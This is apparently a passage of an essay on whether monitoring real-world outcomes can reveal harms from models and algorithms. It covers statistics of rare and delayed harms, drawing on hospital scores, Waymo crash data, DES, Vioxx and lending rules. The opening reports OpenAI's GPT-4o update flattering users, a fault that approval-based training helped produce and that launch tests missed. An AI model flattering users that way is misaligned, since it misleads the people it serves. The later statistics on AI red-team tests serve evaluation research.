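Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old one. The results were good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was "slightly off", but the company had no test for flattery and decided to trust the users' response. User approval had helped to shape the model, so it was a poor check on whether the model now flattered users too much.

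OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, concluded by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the old version on Monday. This counts in favour of monitoring, because real use revealed a fault within days that the tests had missed. Dai and colleagues largely credit users who posted strange conversations online. They note that the flattery was widespread and entertaining to post about, whereas a dull fault that affects a small group might never attract attention.

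OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That may help, but a person can be satisfied for a long time with a chatbot that gives them bad advice.

### What it takes to choose a better outcome

A supporter of outcome monitoring can reply that the remedy in these cases is recording better outcomes, not understanding the model. The health-care algorithm is good evidence for this. After the study, its manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the same inputs and training process but had the algorithm predict a mixture of health and cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. Data on outcomes had exposed the fault, and reducing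 it did not require anyone to work out how the algorithm combined its inputs.

Obermeyer and colleagues needed to know that the algorithm predicted cost, and outsiders often can't find out what a commercial product predicts. They also had to know that equally ill people can receive unequal care, and to think of comparing Black and White patients. They write that producing better labels requires "deep understanding of the domain".

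Somebody has to decide what a predictive model should predict, because that choice can't be made from data alone. This is true even under the common view, described in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, that people who build these models can remain "entirely atheoretical" and give the algorithm all the available data. Obermeyer and colleagues trained one model to predict total cost and another to predict chronic conditions, and each predicted the other's outcome reasonably well. Yet Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group under the cost model and 26.7% under the chronic conditions model.

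Tracking several outcomes gives some protection against missing a harm. Kleinberg and colleagues trained their algorithm on missed court dates, then checked whether it would do worse on other outcomes judges might care about. In their simulation, re-arrests for murder, rape and robbery fell by 13.3%, and the share of minority defendants in jail barely changed. These checks are reassuring only about the outcomes the researchers thought to include.

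A hospital that wants to certify a model from its record has to decide which outcomes to track first, because a harm that nobody tracks won't appear in the record. In the health-care case, someone who knew what the algorithm predicted could have foreseen the problem, since researchers had known for at least two decades that Black patients received less care for the same needs. Foreseeing harms is harder with a chatbot that people can use for almost anything. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery before the update but had not included it in its launch tests, and it said that a year earlier it had not seen as many people asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

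## Rare harms and the number of cases needed to detect them

The second premise is that the harm is frequent enough to detect. Even a hospital that has chosen the right outcome and records it for every patient must wait until enough harms have occurred. Fairly simple mathematics can show whether the premise holds. It often does for common harms, but the number of cases needed grows quickly as harms get rarer.

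### The rule of three

Harm is easiest to monitor when people immediately recognise it as the model's fault. For example, a program that calculates drug doses might, in rare cases, order ten times the correct dose. If it has handled n patients without making this error, how common could the error still be?

Let p be the true error rate, and assume that the cases are independent, so an error in one doesn't make an error in another more likely. Each case goes well with probability 1 − p, so all n go well with probability (1 − p)^n. A high error rate would make a clean record very unlikely. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate left is the one for which

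(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" in 1983. After 300 cases without an error, the hospital can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. It needs about 30,000 such cases to say that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. At 5,000 patients a year that takes six years, and any change to the program during that time would put in doubt whether the earlier cases still count.

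These are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower, or zero. The 30,000 cases are enough only if none has an error. A single error raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the hospital would then need about 47,000 cases to reach the same conclusion.

Real cases are also less independent than the formula assumes. Patients on one ward share staff, equipment and a local way of entering data, so a fault that doesn't harm one of them probably won't harm the others. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a standard rough correction, dividing n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases in each cluster and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 to 1. If patients come in clusters of 25 and ρ is only 0.1, 30,000 patients provide about as much information as 8,800 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 2,900.

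### When the harm looks like ordinary illness

Patients deteriorate and die in hospital with or without a model, so most of the harm from a clinical score would be a few extra cases on top of those that would have happened anyway. To detect that harm, the hospital has to compare patients treated with the model and patients treated without it.

Call the rate of harm p₁ without the model and p₂ with it, and put n patients in each group. The difference between the two observed rates varies by chance, with a standard error of

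√{[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n}

At the usual 5% threshold (two-sided, meaning the test looks for a change in either direction), an observed difference counts as real if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. A study also needs enough statistical power, which is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. For 80% power, the true difference has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold, or 2.80 in all. Setting p₂ − p₁ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives

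n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

| Base rate of the harm | Patients per group to detect a doubling | Patients per group to detect a 10% rise |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 430 | 31,000 |
| 1% | 2,300 | 163,000 |
| 0.1% | 23,500 | 1.65 million |
| 0.01% | 235,000 | 16.5 million |

Detecting a doubling in a rare harm takes about 24 cases in the group without the model and 47 in the group with it, however rare the harm is. If the harm is ten times rarer, a study needs ten times as many patients to observe that many cases.

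Detecting a 10% rise in a harm takes about 70 times as many patients as detecting a doubling. Yet if a million patients face a 1% risk, raising that risk by a tenth harms 1,000 more of them. The Duke study of the National Early Warning Score had about 42,000 patients in each group, which is large for hospital research. A study of that size can reliably detect a rise of about a fifth in a harm with a 1% base rate.

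Monitoring only the subgroup that is harmed can greatly reduce the number of cases needed. In the imaginary pneumonia hospital, sending home the 50 asthmatics who came in each year raised their deaths from 3 to 10 a year. By the formula, detecting this increase among asthmatics takes about 90 of them before the change and 90 after it, or a little under two years of patients for each period. Detecting it in the hospital's total deaths takes about 32,000 patients before and 32,000 after, or 32 years for each period at 1,000 patients a year.

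But a hospital that doesn't know which condition to watch might run a separate test for each of the 46 features in the pneumonia data. It should expect two or three false alarms even when the model harms nobody. The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% threshold among the 46 tests, but this roughly doubles the number of asthmatics needed, to about 190 in each group. When a harm is spread evenly over all patients, checking a subgroup doesn't reduce the number of patients needed. To confirm that a 0.1% risk has doubled among the tenth of patients who are over 85, the hospital needs 23,500 of them in each group, which means 235,000 patients of all ages in each group.

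Repeated checks also make false alarms more likely. A hospital that tests its growing data ten times, using the 5% threshold each time, has about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm. If it divides the threshold by ten to prevent this, it needs about 40,000 patients per group instead of 23,500 to detect a doubling in the rate of harm from 0.1% to 0.2%. Sequential methods, which are designed for repeated checks, need fewer than 40,000.

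### Software that has never failed

Aircraft are the extreme case. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a requirement that airliners have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation, and examines how much anyone could learn about such a system by watching it run without failing.

Assume that a program fails at a constant but unknown rate of λ failures per hour. The chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). Someone who has no idea what λ is might start by treating every value as equally plausible, which statisticians call a flat prior. After t hours without a failure, Bayes' theorem gives more weight to the values of λ that made a clean run likely. The new weights are t·e^(−λt), where the factor t makes them add up to 1. The chance of surviving another s hours is the average of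 e^(−λs) under those weights:

∫ e^(−λs) · t·e^(−λt) dλ = t / (t + s), with λ running from zero to infinity

If s equals t, the answer is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has even odds of running for another 1,000. For a 90% chance of running for the next 1,000 hours, it must already have run for 9,000 without failing. For even odds of running for a billion more hours, it must already have run for a billion, or about 114,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would cut that to 114 years, provided the copies met different conditions and nobody changed the program.

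The flat prior, which Littlewood and Strigini themselves call "rather unrealistic", gives the same probability to a program failing between 1,000 and 1,001 times an hour as to it failing less than once an hour. So they also worked out what someone would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that a program had a 50% chance of surviving a million. In one of their examples, the person must start by giving it a 45.8% chance. The test raises this only to 50%, so nearly all of the confidence was there before the test.

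Strong prior confidence could be reasonable if it came from good evidence, such as a development method that had always worked. But a company has usually completed only a few comparable projects. If we start out knowing nothing about the method, then after n successes in n projects, the probability that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, the next project still has about an 8% chance of falling short.

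Finding and fixing faults makes a system more reliable, but with diminishing returns. In test data from a command and control system, increasing testing nearly twelvefold lengthened the expected time to the next failure less than fourfold. Testers tend to find the frequent faults first, so the remaining ones are rare. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so engineers need another long run without failures before they can trust the repair.

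Even a fleet's whole working life may be too short to show that its aircraft meet the requirement. Littlewood and Strigini cite an estimate that 1,000 aircraft that only just met it would have about a 10% chance of one such failure in 30 years, which implies about 100 million hours of operation. If the fleet had no failures in that time, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 3 in 100 million hours, still 30 times the permitted rate. The guidelines for certifying aircraft software at the time therefore set no numerical target for software errors and called for good development practice instead. Littlewood and Strigini thought this approach fell far short of providing the assurance needed.

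### Deaths per hundred million miles

Driving is a better test of the premise, because crashes are common and deaths are rare. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organisation RAND, calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. In 2013, human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

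Showing that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers takes many more miles. If their true death rate were 20% lower than the human rate, they would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating an improvement, or 215 billion if it were 5% lower. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so demonstrating a 20% improvement in the injury rate would take only 161 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving alone before selling the cars.

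At the time, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles. Waymo, which grew out of that project, reported in September 2026 that its driverless taxis had covered more than 270 million miles by the end of June. The company compares the taxis' crashes, regardless of fault, with an estimate for human drivers in the same areas.

| Over 271.3 million miles | Human drivers, estimated | Waymo's cars |
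|---|---|---|
| Crashes causing any injury | about 1,020 | about 180 |
| Crashes causing serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 |

Chance can't plausibly explain either gap. The comparison is weakened because the human figures rest partly on an estimate of how many crashes go unreported. Waymo also leaves a crash out of the serious category until it obtains a police report, but a few missing crashes would not close a gap of 55.

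Outside researchers have found a similar pattern. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared driverless cars with human drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. Their rate for crashes of all kinds was 68% lower overall but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

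Small samples can also make a model look safer than it is. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, where its cars have driven 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would be expected to have about two such crashes over that distance, and a fleet with the same crash rate would have none about 15% of the time.

Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes. Its 271 million miles are very close to the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but that distance is enough only if nobody dies, and Waymo does not publish a separate count of deaths. One death would raise the distance needed to about 435 million miles. The 2013 death rate they used is also a poor match for Waymo's figures, because it covers every kind of road in the whole country, while Waymo reports only on surface streets in five metropolitan areas.

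Waymo uses tests and a structured safety argument to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release. It uses the crash record only later, to check that process, even though its record for injuries is about as good as outcome monitoring gets. Waymo also could not have collected most of the miles in that record without first putting the cars into service.

### How much a clean record should change someone's mind

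Kaur studies the same problem using tests in which people try to provoke harmful answers from an AI model. One widely used set, AdvBench, has 520 prompts. If a model gives no harmful answers to any of them, how much safer should we think it is?

How much we learn from a test with no harmful answers depends on which harm rates we are comparing. If a model's true rate of harmful answers is 0.001, it has a 59% chance of answering 520 independent prompts without a harmful answer. If the rate is 0.0005, the chance is 77%. The likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other, is 0.77. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should therefore lower the probability of the higher rate only slightly, from 50% to 44%.

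| Rates compared | Chance of a clean result at the higher rate | Chance at the lower rate | Likelihood ratio | A 50% belief in the higher rate becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.5% | 7.4% | 0.07 | 7% |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 59% | 77% | 0.77 | 44% |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 95% | 97% | 0.97 | 49% |

The same clean result is strong evidence against a harm rate of 1%, because at that rate we would expect about five harmful answers. Kaur uses this to argue against people who dismiss such tests altogether. The argument seems right to me, since a test of modest size can provide strong evidence about common harms even though it provides almost none about rare ones.

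The strength of evidence needed depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks that releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. If the regulator starts out considering two harm rates equally likely, the likelihood ratio of the higher rate to the lower has to fall to 0.01 to justify release. Reaching that ratio takes 915 trials without harm when the rates are 1% and 0.5%, but 92,097 when they are 0.01% and 0.005%.

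Comparing two models can also take many more trials than certifying one. About 300 trials without harm are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that a model's rate of harm is below 1%. Detecting that a new version has cut the rate from 1% to 0.5% takes 4,670 trials of each version, by the same formula used for patients. A company can therefore have good evidence that a model meets a modest standard but very little evidence that its latest version is an improvement.

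Testers can sometimes get stronger evidence from fewer cases by searching for a failure instead of waiting for one. Kaur gives a hypothetical campaign of attacks that succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If one campaign fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.11. Matching that with ordinary prompts would take about 4,400 of them at a rate of 0.001. But the testers have to know how often the campaign succeeds against each kind of model, which means trying it on models they already know are dangerous. Researchers have also tried to estimate rare failures from a model's internals. Both methods go beyond monitoring ordinary use.

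### When millions of people use the same model

These numbers are easier to reach for a product used on a very large scale. Algorithms like the one that predicted health-care costs are applied to about 200 million people a year. A harm that affects 1 in 10,000 of them would happen 20,000 times a year, and the 470,000 patients needed to detect a doubling are less than a quarter of 1% of the total. Littlewood and Strigini accept that some complex software is extremely reliable, and that people know this from running very many copies. Before a large outage in January 1990, the Bell system's telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a limit of three minutes out of service per year.

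This is a good reply for harms that are rare but limited in size. Small trials of a medicine can't detect a side effect that occurs in one patient in 50,000, but a national register might.

Monitoring can detect harms only after they happen. If a model doubles a rare risk, the group exposed to it suffers about 24 extra harms by the time the study has 80% power to detect the increase. If the model raises the risk by 10%, the group suffers about 165 extra harms. These numbers barely depend on the base rate. Society may accept 24 extra cases of a treatable side effect in order to discover it, but not 24 extra airliner crashes.

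Pooling cases across hospitals also works only if the hospitals record the harm in the same way, share their records, and use the same version of the model. Waymo combines the miles from all of its software versions, partly because splitting them would leave too few for a useful comparison. If a new version had serious crashes at the same rate as human drivers, it would be expected to have about two in 10 million miles, and it would have none about 12% of the time. Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week, so the company could find out fairly soon whether a new version has fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Deaths are far rarer, so a version might be replaced long before anyone could make the same comparison for them.

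### When a few events do most of the harm

So far each harm has counted the same, but some harms are thousands of times worse than others. Imagine a model that makes a million decisions a year. One decision in 1,000 causes a small loss, which we can call one unit. One in 10 million causes a disaster that costs 100,000 units. The expected loss per decision is

0.001 × 1 + 0.0000001 × 100,000 = 0.001 + 0.01 = 0.011

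The disasters account for 91% of the expected harm, but about nine years in ten have none. In a typical year, someone who averages the recorded losses gets 0.001 per decision, an eleventh of the true figure. The average will also look precise, because it is based on about 1,000 small losses that vary little from year to year. A confidence interval calculated from those losses would not reflect the risk of a disaster.

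The mistake can make the worse of two versions look better. If a new version halves the small losses but doubles the chance of a disaster, its expected loss is 0.0205 per decision, nearly twice the old version's. But there is an 82% chance that its first year passes without a disaster, in which case the recorded harm will have fallen by half. To show that disasters contribute no more to the expected loss than the small losses do, the disaster rate would have to be shown to be below 1 in 100 million decisions. By the rule of three, that takes 300 million decisions without a disaster, or 300 years.

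Harms can also vary continuously in size. For example, most software faults may delay a few people, while a very few stop a whole country's hospitals. Statisticians often describe such harms with a power law, in which the chance that an event is larger than x (measured in multiples of the smallest event) is x^(−α). The lower α is, the more of the total harm comes from the largest events. When α is above 1, the worst events, making up a fraction q of all events, account for a share q^((α − 1)/α) of the expected harm. With α = 1.1, the worst one in 1,000 events accounts for 53% of it, and the worst one in a million for 28%. Someone who has seen only 1,000 events has probably seen none of the worst one in a million. When α is 1 or less, the expected harm is mathematically infinite, and the average never converges however much data people collect. In reality something always limits the damage,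 but the average then depends mainly on that limit, and ordinary events give little information about it.

People can sometimes choose how low a failure rate they need to show by testing. Under guidelines for the British nuclear industry in the early 1990s, assessors could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Plants had to rely on separate safety mechanisms for the rest of the protection. About 30,000 test demands without a failure are enough to support a claim of one failure in 10,000, and running that many is practical. But assessors have to know how the plant is built to claim that the other mechanisms would still work when the software failed.

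Although each prediction from a clinical score concerns one patient, a faulty update could cause an extreme event by reaching 500 hospitals overnight. The patients affected would all be part of a single event, so the relevant number of trials is the number of updates. Even with records on millions of patients, a manufacturer that has released 20 updates without a disaster can rule out only a disaster rate above about 14% per update.

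## Harms that appear late

Some harms take months or years to develop. If a score misses a patient's bowel cancer, the tumour may cause no symptoms for a year or more while the hospital keeps scoring new patients. The third premise is that the harm appears early enough for the hospital to protect most of the patients at risk.

### Adding up the delay

Several delays come before any response to a harm. The hospital has to score enough patients for a study, the harm has to develop, doctors have to diagnose and report it, and someone has to analyse the reports and act on them. If the hospital keeps using the model throughout, the number of people exposed is the number it scores each week multiplied by the total delay in weeks.

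Suppose a group of hospitals scores 2,000 patients a week with a model that doubles the risk of some harm from 1 in 2,000 to 2 in 2,000. The harm takes 78 weeks to appear. By the sample-size formula for rare harms, detecting the increase requires about 47,000 patients scored with the model and as many treated without it. The hospitals already have records for the second group.

| Stage | Weeks |
|---|---|
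| Hospitals score 47,000 patients | 24 |
| The harm develops in the last of them | 78 |
| Reports reach the analysts | 13 |
| Total | 115 |

Even if the analysts finish instantly and the hospitals switch the model off that day, the model has already scored 230,000 patients and has harmed or will harm about 115 of them. Only about 37 of those harms have appeared by then, because the harm takes 78 weeks to develop. Switching off the model won't prevent the other 78. If the harm had appeared immediately, the analysts would have had their answer after 37 weeks, and the model would have harmed about 37 people in total.

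Let r be the number of patients scored each week, n the number the study needs, L the time the harm takes to develop, and R the time people take to report it and respond. Then

people exposed = r × (n/r + L + R) = n + r(L + R)

Wide use makes rare harms easier to detect, but it also exposes more people to a late harm before anyone detects it. The first term stays the same however widely hospitals use the model, while the second grows with r. If the hospitals scored 20,000 patients a week, they would reach 47,000 in less than three weeks but wouldn't have their answer until about 93 weeks had passed. By then they would have exposed almost 1.9 million people and caused about 930 extra harms.

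Developers also replace models. If this one changes every 26 weeks, the first version scores 52,000 patients, which is enough for the study. The result arrives 89 weeks after the first version was replaced, when the fifth is in use. The result might still help the patients whom the first version scored, but it is weak evidence about the fifth unless there is reason to think both versions have the same fault.

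With a new version every 13 weeks, no single version scores enough patients. The hospitals could pool two versions, but if only one of them has the fault, the pooled risk rises by half instead of doubling. Detecting that smaller increase takes about 157,000 patients in each group.

### A drug that harmed the next generation

American doctors prescribed diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen, to pregnant women from 1940 to 1971, hoping to prevent miscarriage. An estimated 5 to 10 million Americans took it or were exposed to it in the womb, according to the National Cancer Institute's *Diethylstilbestrol (DES) Exposure and Cancer*.

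*Adverse Health Outcomes in Women Exposed In-Utero to Diethylstilbestrol* (Hoover, 2011) lists four controlled trials of diethylstilbestrol (DES) from 1953 to 1955 that found no benefit. The largest compared 840 women who took the drug with 806 who did not. Yet a 1957 advertisement in a major medical journal recommended DES for "ALL pregnancies". According to *Revisiting Estrogen for the Treatment of Endocrine-Resistant Breast Cancer*, about 25,000 pregnant women a year received it between 1960 and 1970, or roughly a quarter of a million in total.

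The trials followed pregnancies and births, but the worst harms appeared in the daughters many years later. In the late 1960s, doctors at a Boston hospital saw a few young women with clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina, a very rare cancer. "None of us had heard of it in young people", their colleague Arthur Herbst recalled in UChicago Medicine's *The DES saga*. Herbst and colleagues compared eight patients with 32 women without the cancer. Seven of the patients' mothers had taken DES, and none of the other women's mothers had. They published this in April 1971, and the FDA soon told doctors to stop prescribing the drug in pregnancy. Doctors in Europe continued prescribing it until 1978.

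Eight patients were enough because this cancer otherwise almost never occurs in young women. Herbst and colleagues also started from the disease and worked back to the drug, so they didn't have to follow thousands of healthy daughters and wait. Monitoring can therefore find a rare, late harm from very few cases if the harm is unusual enough for doctors to notice.

DES also caused late harms that look like ordinary bad luck. These are the National Cancer Institute's figures for the risk by age 45:

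| | Daughters exposed to DES | Other women |
|---|---|---|
| Infertility | 33% | 15% |
| Premature delivery | 53% | 18% |
| Ectopic pregnancy | 15% | 3% |

These harms were far more common than the cancer, which only about 1 in 1,000 daughters developed. But they couldn't appear until the daughters tried to have children, and a doctor treating one infertile woman would have had little reason to ask what her mother took. A monitoring system that followed only the women who took DES would have missed all three.

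Researchers still do not know when the cancer risk from DES ends. *Risk of clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina and cervix among US women* (White, Weir and colleagues, 2022) compared women born from 1947 to 1971 with women born earlier. At ages 60 to 64, the later group had 1.8 times the expected number of cases (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 3.41). The researchers knew when the women were born but not whether their mothers had taken DES. Most had not, so the comparison may greatly understate the risk to women who were exposed.

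### Eighty million users of a painkiller

With rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx, most of the delay came after the first evidence of harm. The dates below come mainly from Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 1999 | The FDA approves rofecoxib |
| June 2000 | The FDA receives a trial with heart attacks in 0.5% of patients on rofecoxib and 0.1% on naproxen, an older painkiller |
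| April 2002 | The label gains a warning about heart attacks and strokes |
| Late 2003 | The World Health Organization's database receives its first report of a heart attack that names rofecoxib as a suspect |
| September 2004 | A trial against placebo shows an increased risk, and Merck withdraws the drug |
| Late 2004 | Reports in the database reach the level that counts as a warning signal |

The trial submitted in 2000 compared rofecoxib with naproxen in 8,076 patients and had no placebo group. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* recounts that the researchers suggested naproxen had protected the heart, which would have made rofecoxib look worse by comparison. The placebo trial ruled out that explanation. *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* reports that 46 patients on rofecoxib and 26 on placebo had heart attacks, strokes or similar events, which are rates of 1.50 and 0.78 per 100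 patient-years.

The trial's investigators said the increase became apparent only after 18 months of treatment. This may overstate how long the harm took to develop, because 72 events are too few to show precisely when a risk began. *Cardiovascular Toxicity of Rofecoxib in Colorectal Cancer* (2007) found more cardiovascular events among patients who had taken the drug for a median of 7.4 months.

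Reports from doctors and patients were even slower. The World Health Organization's database eventually held 2,422 reports of heart attacks in people taking rofecoxib. About 93% of these heart attacks happened before the withdrawal, but people reported them only after the risk became public. Doctors had little reason to suspect the drug because heart attacks are common and many users had arthritis, which can itself raise the risk.

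Medical records are kept whether or not anyone suspects a drug. Patadia and colleagues searched records covering 30 million Europeans and found that an association between rofecoxib and heart attacks was detectable in data up to the third quarter of 2000. Their method did not correct for other differences between users and non-users, and they note that such data can take six months to a year to become available. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) used British records and corrected for more of these differences. It needed two years of data to detect the harm when comparing each patient's use of rofecoxib just before a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with the same patient's earlier use, and three years when comparing different patients.

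This is good evidence that better monitoring could have shortened the delay. But both teams knew which drug and which harm to look for. A system that checked thousands of drugs against hundreds of illnesses would have needed a stricter threshold to avoid constant false alarms, so it would probably have taken longer.

Over 80 million people took rofecoxib in a little more than five years. If they started at a steady rate, each month of delay exposed another 1.25 million. Moslemzadeh and colleagues suggest that the drug may have caused 1.3 million extra heart attacks and strokes. They reached this figure by applying the placebo trial's excess of 16 events per 1,000 patients to every user. The true number is probably lower, because the trial tested three years of treatment and many people took the drug only briefly.

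### Using an earlier sign in place of the harm

The usual way to shorten the wait is to measure a surrogate endpoint, a proxy outcome that appears before the harm. For example, regulators approve drugs for high blood pressure based on their effect on blood pressure, without waiting to count strokes. In the hospital example, if a blood test 13 weeks after scoring could identify the patients who would later suffer the harm, the answer would come after 50 weeks instead of 115, with about 50 people harmed.

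A surrogate has to do more than predict the outcome. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict condition. Let Z be the treatment a patient receives, S the surrogate and T the true outcome. The surrogate is valid if

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

A surrogate can fully stand in for an outcome if, once we know a patient's surrogate result, also knowing their treatment doesn't help us predict their outcome. This requires the treatment's whole effect on the outcome to pass through the surrogate. A single trial can rarely establish that, so researchers also look across many trials to see whether the treatments that improved the surrogate most also improved the outcome most.

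The best-known failure involves heart-rhythm drugs. People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress the extra beats, so doctors prescribed them, reasonably believing they would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this belief by first giving patients a drug to see whether their extra beats subsided, then randomly assigning those who had responded to continue with the drug or switch to a placebo.

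The organisers stopped this part of the trial in 1989, after patients had spent an average of ten months in it. According to the final report in 1991, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. The organisers stopped testing a third drug, moricizine, in 1991. The surrogate, a count of extra heartbeats, had correctly predicted deaths in untreated patients, and the drugs had lowered it. But the drugs apparently also triggered other, fatal disturbances of the heart's rhythm, which the count did not capture.

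A model can also cause harm that a surrogate outcome doesn't measure. A hospital might judge a sepsis model by how quickly flagged patients receive antibiotics, since faster treatment usually helps. If nurses hurry to those patients and neglect others, deaths could rise even as flagged patients get antibiotics faster. To trust the surrogate, the hospital needs some idea of all the important ways that using the model could affect survival.

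### Lending rules that do harm later

Lenders face a similar delay. In a widely used set of American credit data, people count as good risks if they do not fall 90 days behind on any account during the next 18 months. A lending rule can therefore look fair on its first day, long before anyone knows how it affects borrowers. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) examines mathematically what happens to borrowers' credit scores.

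In their model, repaying a loan raises a borrower's score, defaulting lowers it, and a refusal leaves it unchanged. Suppose repayment adds 75 points and default subtracts 150, while the bank gains 1 unit from a repaid loan and loses 5 from a default. If p is the chance of repayment, then on average

change in score = 75p − 150(1 − p), which is positive when p is above 67%

profit = p − 5(1 − p), which is positive when p is above 83%

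The bank is more cautious here than the borrower needs to be, because it loses much more from a default than it earns from a repayment. Liu and colleagues assume that banks are generally more cautious than borrowers need to be. Under that assumption, a bank that only maximises profit never lowers a group's average score, though it refuses some people whom a loan would have helped.

In a hypothetical disadvantaged group of 100 applicants, 20 have a 90% chance of repaying, 20 have a 75% chance and 60 have a 50% chance. The bank lends to the safest first.

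| Share of the group that gets a loan | Average change in score across the group |
|---|---|
| 20%, which maximises profit | +10.5 |
| 40% | +14.3 |
| 90% | −4.5 |

One common fairness rule, demographic parity, requires the bank to lend to the same share of every group. The rule helps this group if that share is 40%, but at 90% the group ends up worse off than before, even though the bank still meets the rule. Another rule, equality of opportunity, requires the bank to lend to the same share of the people in each group who would repay. Liu and colleagues prove that either rule can raise or lower the disadvantaged group's average score, and that neither is always better.

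Their analysis follows the borrowers through one round of lending. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) study what happens when the same people apply again. They vary how much weight the lender gives to fairness, from 0 to 1, and assume that a given score implies the same chance of repayment before and after the first loan. They simulate 500,000 applicants using American credit data, with the point changes above and a loss of 50 points for anyone refused.

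When fairness meant reducing refusals in the worst-off group, giving fairness little weight was a mistake even for the lender. For every weight below about 0.19, some higher weight was better for the lender or that group and no worse for the other. At 0.19, the cut-off for Black applicants fell from about 655 to 580, and the cut-off for white applicants didn't change. Some of the newly accepted borrowers repaid and came back as safer customers. When fairness meant closing the gap between the groups, the lender's gain disappeared because it also refused more white applicants.

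Valdrighi and colleagues simulated an extreme case in which credit scores could never rise and fell by 150 points after a default. Lending to riskier Black applicants made them less likely to repay in future, yet the lender's decisions became more accurate. A lender that tracked accuracy would therefore have seen an improvement while these borrowers were being harmed. Accuracy rose because any decision about someone with a 50% chance of repaying will be wrong half the time, but if a default cuts that chance to 20%, refusing the person next time is right four times out of five.

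These results come from simplified models, not from observations of what loans did to real borrowers. Researchers have also proposed ways to address late effects before a model is released. *FairSense* (2025) simulates how a lending system and its applicants would affect each other over time. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) trains a model to keep its delayed impact within set limits, using a measure of how an earlier model's decisions affected each person. The simulation's accuracy depends on its assumptions about borrowers, and the training method can't be used until someone has collected late outcomes from an earlier model. Both methods require knowing how decisions affect people, but a lender could know that without understanding how its model calculates a score.

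### Staged release and long-term follow-up

Hospitals can stop using a model on new patients while they wait for results. In the earlier example, they could score the 47,000 patients they need, then pause for 91 weeks until the results arrive. If the model is harmful, it would harm about 24 extra people instead of 115. They could also start with a quarter of the hospitals and continue without pausing. That would harm about 46 people, but the answer would take 185 weeks.

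The pause harms patients if the model is useful, because 182,000 of them go without it. If the model saves one life in every 10,000 patients, about 18 people die who would have lived. If we count each late harm as equal to a death, the pause is worthwhile only when the hospitals think the chance that the model has the fault is above 20%. The hospitals also have to keep the same version for over two years, even if the developer has built a better one.

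Long-term registries, which record who was exposed and follow them for years, don't require a pause. They can shorten the time it takes to report a harm, and they let doctors find the people still at risk. In the example, this could help many of the 78 patients whose harm has not yet appeared, if it is treatable.

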